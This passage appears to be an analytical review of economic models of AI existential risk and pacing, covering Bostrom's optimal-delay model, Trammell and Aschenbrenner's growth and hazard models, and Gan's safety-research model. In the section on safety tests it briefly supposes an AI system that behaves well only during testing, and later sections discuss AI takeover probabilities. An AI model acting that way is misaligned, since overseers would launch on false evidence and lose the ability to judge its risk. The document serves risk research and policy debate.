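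The length of life after the launch matters much less. In the simple model, if people lived forever after a successful launch, the best delay with progress of 10 percent a year would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. One of Bostrom's commenters called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and claimed that a million or a billion years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom answered that this does not happen in his more complete models.

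### Why the best delay rises and then falls

Faster safety progress makes each year of waiting more valuable, so it is worth waiting longer to reach a lower risk. But it also brings the risk down sooner, which shortens the delay.

When safety progress is very slow, waiting is not worthwhile. At 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point, which raises the chance of success by about 1 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die during that year. At this starting risk, waiting becomes worthwhile only when progress exceeds about 2.3 percent a year. Above that rate, the optimal delay rises quickly, to 4.4 years at 3 percent, and peaks at about 9.6 years when progress is between 7 and 8 percent. When progress is faster still, the risk falls so quickly that the planner waits less time and still launches at a lower risk.

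As the assumed rate of safety improvement rises from 5 to 20 percent a year, the best delay varies by little more than two years, but the risk at launch falls from 32 percent to 10 percent. Two advisers who assume different rates could therefore recommend nearly the same delay while one expects three times as much risk at launch. Reporting only the delay would make the result look much less sensitive to the safety assumption than it is.

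The best launch date can be extremely sensitive to the rate of safety progress even when changing the date has little effect on expected remaining life. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, noted that an immediate launch is sometimes best even when the risk is 95 percent. In Bostrom's simple model, this happens only if there is no safety progress. With progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 17 years, but waiting that long raises expected remaining life only from 70 years to 74. With progress of 1 percent a year and the same starting risk, Bostrom's table gives a best delay of 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that this was a typing error and that the formula gives 31.4.

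A wrong forecast of progress can reduce expected remaining life. Suppose a planner expects 10 percent a year and waits 9.4 years before launching, but the true rate was 1 percent. The risk at launch is 46 percent instead of 19, and expected remaining life is 612 years, less than the 700 years from launching at once. A planner who expects 1 percent when the true rate is 10 launches immediately and gets 700 years, when waiting would have given 910. In this example, underestimating progress loses more years than overestimating it, though that ranking depends on counting only existing people.

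The commenter who rebuilt the model also worried that the planner would never launch, because people who found a best delay of three years would get the same answer when they repeated the calculation a year later. This doesn't happen if safety improves as expected. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, it drops from 50 to 45 percent in the first year, and the delay given by the formula drops from 9.4 years to 8.4, exactly one year less. But if the risk is still 50 percent after a year and the planner still expects 10 percent progress, the formula gives 9.4 years again. If this happens every year, the planner never launches. To avoid this, the planner has to revise the expected rate of progress as well as the current risk.

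### How the value of future life changes the result

The simple model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year of life now. Bostrom relaxes this in stages. He first applies a discount rate of 3 percent, so each year of life counts for less the later it comes. He then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he adds diminishing returns, so extra years matter less to someone who already expects a long life. The table shows his results for a starting risk of 50 percent. The changes accumulate from one column to the next.

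| Yearly safety progress | Life-years only | With discounting | With better life after launch | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves by half each year, these choices hardly matter, because waiting for a safe launch is acceptable under any of them. At 1 percent a year, the result ranges from launching now to waiting 29 years, depending on the choices made. Someone who expects slow progress therefore needs a much more careful account of what future life is worth than someone who expects fast progress.

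All four columns still leave out future generations, and this omission drew more criticism than anything else in the paper. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that even existing people want their children to live happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective as a complete view and had studied it as one component of a more plausible one. He also argued that concern for one's children favors delay but concern for one's parents favors an early launch, because older people gain more from it.

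The commenter who found the typing error also reran the model to test how much the exclusion matters, assuming that people accept a 10 percent cut in their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Launch risk falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and existing people can still expect to live about 1,000 more years. The delay was at least four years in every case the commenter tested. If safety does not improve during the delay, however, people give up life expectancy without making the launch any safer.

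### When some of the risk cannot be removed

In the models so far, waiting long enough brings the launch risk arbitrarily close to zero. But some of this risk may be impossible to remove before launch, for example if certain faults appear only once a system has real power. Bostrom does not include a minimum risk of this kind. The following calculation, which is not his, adds one to his simple model.

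Let f be the level below which the launch risk cannot fall, so that only the part above f declines:

p(t) = f + (p₀ − f)e^(−rt).

The same balance of gains and losses now gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[(p₀ − f)(m₀ + r)/(m₀(1 − f) − m₁)].

| Floor (f) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10% | 8.3 years | 27% |
| 20% | 6.7 years | 35% |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 43% |
| 40% | None | 50% |

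The table assumes a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year. A higher floor makes the launch more dangerous but favors launching earlier, because waiting can reduce only the risk above the floor, which shrinks as the floor rises. At a floor of 40 percent, the reducible risk is too small to justify any delay.

This result depends on the planner having no better option than to launch eventually. That is true here because even a launch with a 50 percent risk gives existing people an expected 700 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. A planner who also cared about future generations might respond to a high floor by refusing to launch or by looking for a different kind of system with a lower floor, but the formula includes neither option.

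A 1 percent floor on launch risk shortens the delay by only about a month, to 9.3 years. This floor applies only once, unlike a floor on a yearly hazard.

### Faster progress once the system exists

A constant rate also leaves out the effect of what researchers have available to study. In Bostrom's multiphase version, progress speeds up once researchers can test AGI and use its abilities in their own work. His numerical scenarios set progress at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

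In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to 30 percent by the time AGI arrives. The burst of progress brings it to 21 percent within four months, and the next year brings it to 16 percent. Five more years would reduce it only to 12 percent. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when progress slows from 25 percent a year to 5 percent.

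Bostrom reports results for eight scenarios and seven starting risks, and some pause is best in 44 of the 56 combinations. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when one phase ends and the next begins, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The conclusion that a short pause is best therefore largely follows from the assumption that rapid progress will be short. Bostrom has a plausible reason for expecting large early gains, but he chose the phase lengths as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. If the rapid progress lasted three years, many of the recommended pauses would be longer.

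Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, with the same starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to skip all ten years before AGI and then pause for 1.3 years. This moves the launch ten years earlier but raises the risk from 16 percent to 26 percent. In Bostrom's valuation, which includes discounting and a better life after launch, the earlier launch is worth the extra ten percentage points of risk.

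This plan depends on how large the burst of progress is when AGI arrives ten years early. Bostrom assumes it would be just as large. His equations subtract the progress that researchers would have made before AGI but leave the later phases unchanged. But researchers would have had ten fewer years to develop theories and ways of inspecting AI systems, so they might learn less from the real system once they had it. With Bostrom's other values, the accelerated plan loses its advantage if launch risk after the pause is above about 33 percent, which would require the burst to be about 40 percent weaker than he assumes. The main question for anyone using this model to argue for speed is whether early preparation matters that much.

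### Learning from safety tests

All the versions so far assume that the planner knows how dangerous the system is. In another version, Bostrom makes the risk at the arrival of AGI unknown. It is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk. A system with a launch risk of 30 percent at that point has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

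If AGI already exists, the first test happens after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate of the risk to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The planner now launches after enough good results and waits after bad ones, rather than choosing a date in advance.

Testing does not always make the launch safer. Bostrom compares the best policy with testing to the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial uncertainty but no tests. In one scenario, testing extends the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. In another, where progress after the burst is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 percent to 16.9. The planner is better off with testing in both cases, because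 good test results make some long waits unnecessary.

The planner can learn from the tests how dangerous the system was to begin with, but not how well the safety work is going, because the risk falls on a fixed schedule that the planner knows in advance. A run of failures can therefore convince the planner that the system started out very dangerous, but never that the research is not working. This is a serious omission in a model of safety progress. A natural extension would give the planner several possible rates of progress as well as several starting risks, so that repeated failures also lowered the expected benefit of waiting longer.

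The results also depend on the tests being unbiased, even if they are imprecise. A system that behaved well only during testing would pass more often than its true risk warranted, and the planner would launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

### What produces the progress

The main objection to calendar-based models is that they lower the launch risk as t increases without representing what produces the progress. A laboratory could spend a pause on safety research, on secretly building a more capable system or on nothing, and the formula would give the same risk at the end. This makes it easy to mistake the assumption that safety research advances during a pause for a finding that pauses reduce risk.

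Bostrom attributes the decline to safety work, and he discusses at length how a pause could go wrong. A pause might push development towards less scrupulous companies or military projects, where alignment efforts could be less competent. Complying with badly designed rules might take time away from useful safety research. Chips and algorithms might continue to improve during the pause, so that AI would advance more abruptly once it ended. But he also thinks that calls for a pause could attract more money for safety research even if they fail. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

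These warnings address part of the objection, but the equations don't include them. The formula uses the same r for a well-run pause and a botched one, though the difference between them can be large. Suppose a planner expects progress of 10 percent a year, but the pause halves the continuous rate r. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is still 8.9 years, but launch risk at the end is 31 percent instead of 19. If the pause cuts r to a quarter, the best delay is only 2.1 years and lowers risk by less than three percentage points. In this model, a pause that stopped safety research would not be worthwhile.

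How a pause comes about also limits how long it can last. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. That might be long enough to cover the burst of rapid progress in his scenarios, which lasts 3.6 months, but not the following year of fairly fast progress. A pause that included that year would require competitors or governments to cooperate, which brings back many of the dangers he lists.

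None of the progress rates in these models comes from measurement. Bostrom includes some that may be unrealistically extreme in order to cover the full range, and in reply to a commenter he advised readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but anyone who uses one row of the table to defend a particular pause needs separate evidence that safety would improve at that rate during it.

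Bostrom's survey of earlier work also describes a 2024 model by Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction while it runs, and a planner chooses how long to run it. The yearly risk is constant, so a pause cannot make the AI safer. Houlden extended the model in the same year to include safety progress from pausing or from investment. Modellers should keep these two sources separate, because if time alone brings progress, any pause makes a later launch safer, but if progress comes from investment, a pause without it only postpones the same danger. Gan takes the investment approach further by making safety depend on a stock of research knowledge.

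## Letting safety follow from technology, wealth and policy

A model in which safety improves with the date cannot show whether faster technological progress would make the world safer, because safety improves at the same pace however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead make the hazard depend on technology, and then on how much consumption a society gives up for safety. They cover all existential risks, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They conclude that speeding up technology in general usually makes long-run survival more likely.

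Aschenbrenner shared a first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum. The equations below come from the joint draft of December 2024, which has a simpler model. A version from December 2025 examines which growth rate minimises risk.

### When the hazard depends only on technology

In the simplest model, the hazard rate is a function h(A) of the technology level A. It can rise or fall as technology advances, but it never reaches zero. Cumulative hazard can be a sum over technology levels as well as over years, because the time spent on a small step dA is dA divided by the speed of progress at that level:

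H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ [h(A) / speed at A] dA.

Speed appears only in the denominator. An acceleration, as the authors define it, takes the world through the same technology levels in the same order but faster, so it cannot raise H. If a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and takes 50 years to cross, it adds 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, and 61 percent of such worlds survive it. At double the speed, it adds 0.25, and 78 percent survive.

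The hazard rate may still rise at first, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum reader suspected that the argument would fail if the coming peak of risk were high enough. In this model the height of the peak makes no difference, since the world has to cross it at some point and a faster crossing means less exposure. The height would matter if going slower gave people time to lower the peak, but here only technology changes the hazard.

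A temporary boom is not an acceleration in this sense. If technology jumps ahead for a few years and then returns to its old path, the world skips nothing, and the boom adds risk whenever the higher level of technology is more dangerous.

Stopping technological progress for good eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard then stays constant at a level above zero. In the paper's example, a disaster returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

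The paper acknowledges two limits. The model gives no reason to expect h(A) will ever fall, so anyone who speeds up technology because of the model is acting on what the paper calls a "blind hope". The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together.

### One history, two explanations

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the second limit with a counterexample. The hazard is now A × x, where x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer. A lower x means more safety, and x follows the calendar:

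x = (1 + t)^(−2).

If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). The total hazard over all future time is finite when k is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Speeding up technology enough to raise k from below 1 to above 1 therefore reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero.

The following extension is not in their draft. If technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 percent. On this path, (1 + t)^(−2) equals A^(−4) in every year, so the same history fits a world in which technology itself brings the safety. A second case has technology growing faster, as (1 + t)^1.5.

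| What lowers x | Survive forever, original path | Survive forever, faster path |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar: x = (1 + t)^(−2) | 13.5% | 0 |
| Technology: x = A^(−4) | 13.5% | 75% |

Even with a perfect record of the hazard and of technology up to the present, a modeller could not tell which row is right, because the two explanations differ only on a path that the world has not taken. To tell them apart, a modeller would need a period in which technology sped up or slowed down relative to calendar time, or direct evidence about what makes the technology safer.

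Technology and the passage of time may both contribute to the fall in x. Suppose that technology accounts for a share s of the fall and time for the rest, so that x = (1 + t)^(−2(1 − s)) × A^(−4s). All values of s fit the original history. On the faster path, the chance of survival is zero if s is one eighth or less, 13.5 percent if it is a quarter, and 51 percent if it is a half. At a quarter, the safety that technology brings exactly cancels the danger it brings, so its speed makes no difference. A modeller who recommends acceleration on these numbers therefore has to show why s should be above a quarter.

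A policy that speeds up AI alone is not the balanced acceleration that the paper analyses. If regulators, courts and safety researchers do not speed up too, the policy is closer to the first row of the table. The paper warns that subsidising risky technologies without bringing forward the ones that reduce risk does not necessarily lower the cumulative hazard.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

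The authors' main model explains where the safety comes from. A planner decides each year what fraction x of potential consumption people may enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or spending on services such as pandemic detection. If potential consumption equals the technology level A, actual consumption is C = A × x. The hazard rate is

h = h₁ × A^α × x^β,

where h₁ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly sacrifices lower it.

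The assumption that β is greater than α means that a society could hold its consumption steady, put all further growth into safety, and see the hazard fall. If β is not greater than α, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls towards zero, however fast the economy grows. For AI, it is a substantial assumption that spending on safety can reduce risk faster than technological progress increases it.

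The planner maximises expected utility and discounts the future at an ordinary rate, with no special concern for distant generations. The utility of consumption is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers utility half as much after consumption has quadrupled as it did before.

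Once the planner begins to pay for safety, the last sacrifice must cost as much as it gains. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It lowers the hazard by about β percent, which is worth β × h × V, where V is the expected value of civilisation's future. Setting the two equal gives

h = C^(1−γ) / (β × V).

The planner therefore tolerates less hazard as the marginal value of consumption falls and the value of the future rises. In this model, safety is a luxury in the economist's sense, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Expected growth also makes caution more worthwhile now, because it raises V.

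Whether civilisation can survive forever depends on γ. When γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard eventually falls exponentially. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for civilisation to survive forever. When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the cost of protecting it, and the hazard settles at a positive level. The table uses the paper's formulas with α = 1, β = 2, 2 percent annual growth and a 2 percent discount rate.

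| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Can civilisation survive forever? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at 0.1% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls as 1/t | No |
| 1.1 | Halves every 730 years | Yes |
| 1.5 | Halves every 173 years | Yes |
| 2 | Halves every 104 years | Yes |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central value from the macroeconomic literature. Economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about saving, work and investment, which are very different from a society's choice about how much comfort to give up to reduce the risk of extinction. Even the small difference between a γ of 1 and 1.1 determines whether long-run survival is possible at all in the model.

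Growth also has to be fast enough. If γ is 1.5 and technology grows as a power of time, it must grow faster than t⁵ for civilisation to have any chance of surviving forever. If γ is below 1, civilisation cannot survive forever at any growth rate, and acceleration can shorten its expected life by bringing the long-run hazard forward.

### A simulated rise and fall

The hazard rises with technology until the planner starts paying for safety, and then it falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and the best-known example is pollution that rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Here the curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils.

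In the simulation, year 0 is 1949 and year 75 is roughly the present. The hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. It peaks at nearly 0.18 percent around year 100, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. The values of h₁, α and β were chosen to match a much-cited figure for present risk and to make the curve easy to see, so the level and date of the peak are not findings.

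They then test a ten-year leap in technology, which raises the chance of surviving forever by about 0.7 percentage points but also raises the risk over the next ten years from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. A modeller who reports only the next decade would conclude that acceleration is dangerous. The same issue came up in the 2019 thread, where the commenter riceissa noticed that faster growth made extinction more likely over the first hundred years. Another commenter, Alex HT, agreed that if AI decides humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of growth will never arrive.

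The model's equations imply that more than nine tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, so the 65 percent depends mainly on how steadily society keeps spending on safety for centuries. Fifty years after the peak, people would be giving up nearly half of what they could consume, and after a hundred years about 70 percent. They would still be consuming twice as much as at the peak. But if voters never agreed to give up more than half, the hazard would start to rise again about 55 years after the peak, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

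Even in a model favourable to growth, making society more patient can lower the hazard rate more than making it richer by a similar proportion. With the paper's simulation values, a permanent 10 percent increase in technology eventually lowers the hazard rate by about 2 percent, while dividing the discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent.

### When progress itself is dangerous

So far, the model has included only state risk. It adds transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, as in the earlier example of ten model generations. If ζ is above 1, each step is riskier the faster it follows the last.

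Without any policy response, moving through a range of technology levels twice as fast multiplies the hazard accumulated over that range by 2^(ζ−1), so acceleration lowers risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. If a planner is already paying for safety, this threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ.

| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed, no policy | Effect with the planner |
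|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves the hazard | Halves it |
| 1 | No change | Cuts it by 43% |
| 2 | Doubles it | Cuts it by 34% |

The last column applies the paper's formula to a brief acceleration, which leaves the value of the future almost unchanged. It also assumes that β is greater than α + ζ, which is now the condition for survival to remain possible.

The planner makes such a difference partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, so two risky experiments run together need only one period of sacrifice. Protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory, so it doesn't offer this advantage. The paper says that its equation exaggerates the advantage. In AI, a published alignment method is like the wastewater monitoring, and the staff who check each new model are like the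 equipment.

If all the danger comes from progress, a complete halt is the safest choice, because the world never takes the later steps. Slowing down without stopping only postpones them. If existing technology also carries any risk, and hurrying makes steps more dangerous, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite but stays above zero, according to the newer version of the paper as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business blog. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's abstract of December 2025, that rate "may easily be high".

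The safest pace of progress can be above zero but slower than the present one. Suppose that existing technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, and that progress adds 1 percent times the square of the number of new generations a year. At one generation a year, the cumulative hazard per generation is 0.02. At half or double that pace it is 0.025, so one a year is best. If existing technology carries only 0.25 percent a year, the best pace is one generation every two years. Stopping is wrong in both cases, but in the second, a world that produces one generation a year should halve its pace. Gan cites the 2026 version for its separation of state risk from transition risk.

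### What if the planner is late?

The planner model passes the test of setting safety effort to zero. If x stays at 1, the hazard rises forever, so none of the safety arises without effort. But the model also assumes that policy is optimal, meaning that society makes the effort when it should, even though the planner cares little about the distant future.

One of the authors' three main caveats is that the benefit of acceleration may shrink or reverse if policy is not optimal, as in the counterexample with the calendar. They argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They do not model such a failure beyond the counterexample, so the following calculation, which is not theirs, adds a delay to their simulation. In this version, the hazard keeps rising with technology until society begins to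 act, at which point society moves straight to the planner's level of sacrifice.

| When society begins to act | Catastrophe within 100 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|
| On time, in about 25 years | 14% | 65% |
| 50 years late | 20% | 61% |
| 100 years late | 29% | 43% |
| 200 years late | 29% | Under 1% |
| Never | 29% | 0 |

A delay of fifty years does surprisingly little damage, because the hazard starts low and takes about 35 years to double. The results for longer delays are probably too optimistic, since after a hundred years of inaction society would have to give up about 70 percent of its potential consumption at once.

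The trigger for action matters as much as the length of the delay. If the society that acts 50 years late does so on reaching a certain level of wealth, the same ten-year leap in technology makes it act sooner and slightly improves its chance of survival. If it acts on a fixed date, perhaps because a treaty takes that long to negotiate, the leap leaves it with more dangerous technology while it waits, and its chance of surviving forever falls from 61 to 59 percent. Anyone who uses the planner model to argue for faster growth therefore has to show that wealth is what prompts governments to act.

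By the paper's own figures, governments already seem to be late. It derives β from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which estimates that spending $400 billion over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. Spending about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption would therefore cut the risk by more than 5 percent, which implies that β is at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2.

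With β at 87 and the other values unchanged, the planner would have been paying for safety since before 1949. It would now be giving up about 3 percent of potential consumption, or more than $2 trillion a year, and the hazard would be about a twentieth of its level without any policy. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. According to the paper, this greatly understates the relevant total, which should include spending on regulation and on work to prevent smaller disasters. Even with those included, it is hard to reach trillions of dollars. Either safety is much more expensive than Shulman and Thornley believe, or the world does not behave like the planner. The paper also cites Shulman and Thornley's chapter as an argument that policy is far from optimal.

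### Critics of the planner and of the hazard equation

In a comment on the earlier draft, which another user quoted in the 2019 thread, Shulman had already objected that treating policy as one global decision was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". By the same reasoning, he argued, the world would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. Even the largest countries bear only a fraction of the harm from a global catastrophe, and politicians think about their terms in office. Shulman also doubted that wealth would help much, because a country that fears conquest may spend on dangerous technology however rich it is.

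This objection implies more than a delay, because it makes cooperation the trigger for safety and gives wealth a minor part. On the other side, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth are consistent with the data, and cites the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a possible example. This is some evidence for the direction of the effect but little evidence for its speed. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) replaces the planner with competitors who stop racing once they are rich enough, though the result is often inefficient.

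Trammell, who supervised the first draft, suggested extending the model to compare faster growth with better international coordination. The 2024 draft still has a single planner and calls for more research on how regulation of risky technologies goes wrong.

Others criticized the first draft's hazard equation, in which risk came from producing consumer goods. Thorstad made a similar complaint, according to a forum *Summary* of his work, though he considered the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. In the thread, riceissa asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. Under the equation, the hazard would stay constant, but riceissa expected it to fall nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

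Trammell conceded in May 2020 that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", and the 2024 draft's treatment of dangerous progress largely addresses this. But he thought most of today's hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. As an illustration, he suggested that if the hazard were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. His reply is weaker for a model that covers AI alone, because that model excludes nuclear stockpiles, and the hazard left after growth stops depends on how dangerous the AI systems already in use are.

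Benjamin Todd asked in the same thread whether direct investment in safety would achieve more than faster growth if society is far from the best policy. Aschenbrenner agreed that this could well be true. He added that a year of slightly faster growth makes people richer in every later year, and so more willing to pay for safety, whereas safety spending might improve safety only temporarily. He made an exception for spending on research that permanently raises the level of safety.

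## Letting safety depend on research effort

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats all safety progress as lasting knowledge, like the research for which Aschenbrenner made his exception. In the model, research needs computing power (compute), which an AI company has to take from its customers or from work on stronger models. A modeller can therefore ask whether a slowdown would leave enough time for the research it is meant to allow.

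### Two proposals for slowing AI down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The paper describes four options. The government could order a pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at perhaps 1 percent per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

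The group wants companies to publish the safety research because it doubts that a regulator could tell safety work from capability work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to share the results with competitors, though it alone had paid for the work. But companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

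The following month, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when trying to make AI safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and expects that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better day-to-day operations, research into what happens inside models, and testing.

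Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the global talks might cover a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their own successors.

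The value of all these measures depends on how much safety a month of research produces. Gan sees Amodei's argument as a reason for optimism, but points out that it includes no number that a regulator could use.

### Gan's equations

The model covers a "takeoff period" between two milestones. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard rate per month is

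[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model with capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase in S of ln 2 (about 0.69) halves both hazards. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case where ζ is 1, speed by itself does not change the total step hazard.

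Safety knowledge grows each month by

σ(F) × y(s), where y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α.

The yield, σ(F), is how much knowledge a month of research adds when the company devotes its usual share of compute, s₀, to safety. The multiplier y(s) adjusts the yield for the actual share, s. Gan sets s₀ at 5 percent and both ψ and α at one half. At that value of α, quadrupling the safety share only doubles the part of learning that depends on it.

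The parameter ψ is the share of usual learning that needs no dedicated compute. It is the closest thing in the model to exogenous progress, because no decision about compute can speed it up or stop it. If a regulator orders a pause and the company gives all its compute to customers, y(s) falls to ψ, so the company still learns at half its usual speed.

The equations also assume that learning depends on the *share* of compute that goes to safety. Because compute doubles every six months, a 5 percent share contains eight times as much compute after 18 months, but adds no more knowledge per month than it did at the start. Gan in effect assumes that researchers need ever more compute to make the same proportional improvement.

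If the yield and the safety share both stay constant, S grows in proportion to time, and the hazard at any given capability falls by a fixed percentage each month. The model then makes the same assumption about safety as the calendar-based models. It differs from them only when a policy changes the safety share or the yield changes with capability.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main numbers from an illustration in the AI Futures Project's proposal. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example". In the example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government caps each company's risk on the advice of independent assessors, the chance falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

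To get a research yield from these figures, Gan has to decide how the cap reduces the risk. Gan models the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, compute stays constant and the company keeps devoting 5 percent of it to safety. Development then follows the full-speed path.

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. Waiting adds only about 0.018 because the first models are not very dangerous, so the year of research must reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. This requires a yield of 0.086 units a month. Each month of research at the usual share then removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

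These numbers are judgments, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of a catastrophe. The 8.3 percent may also reflect the effects of measures other than research. The AI Futures Project expects a risk cap to encourage companies to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw those that misbehave. But Gan attributes the whole reduction to knowledge gained during the pause.

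The assumed yield is high compared with those in the calendar-based models. Removing 8.3 percent a month amounts to 64 percent a year, while Bostrom assumes 70 percent a year only for the first few months after AGI arrives. The 5 percent safety share looks more realistic. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper by Gan, cites Anthropic's figure that safety took up about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

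The table applies Gan's formula to several ways of using compute.

| Use of compute | Safety share | Speed of learning | Later hazard removed per month | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| Usual allocation | 5% | 1 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| AI Futures Project's example minimum | 25% | 1.6 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| Capability research stops and safety gets its compute | 55% | 2.2 | 17.0% | 3.7 |
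| All to safety | 100% | 2.7 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

Using twenty times as much compute makes learning less than three times as fast. In this model, a company that has neglected safety cannot make up for it with a short burst of spending.

### The minimum learning time

A regulator might make two promises about the takeoff period. The first is that the hazard rate will not exceed a ceiling, which Gan sets at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. China is only four to eight months behind, but much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms, so it would advance more slowly without them.

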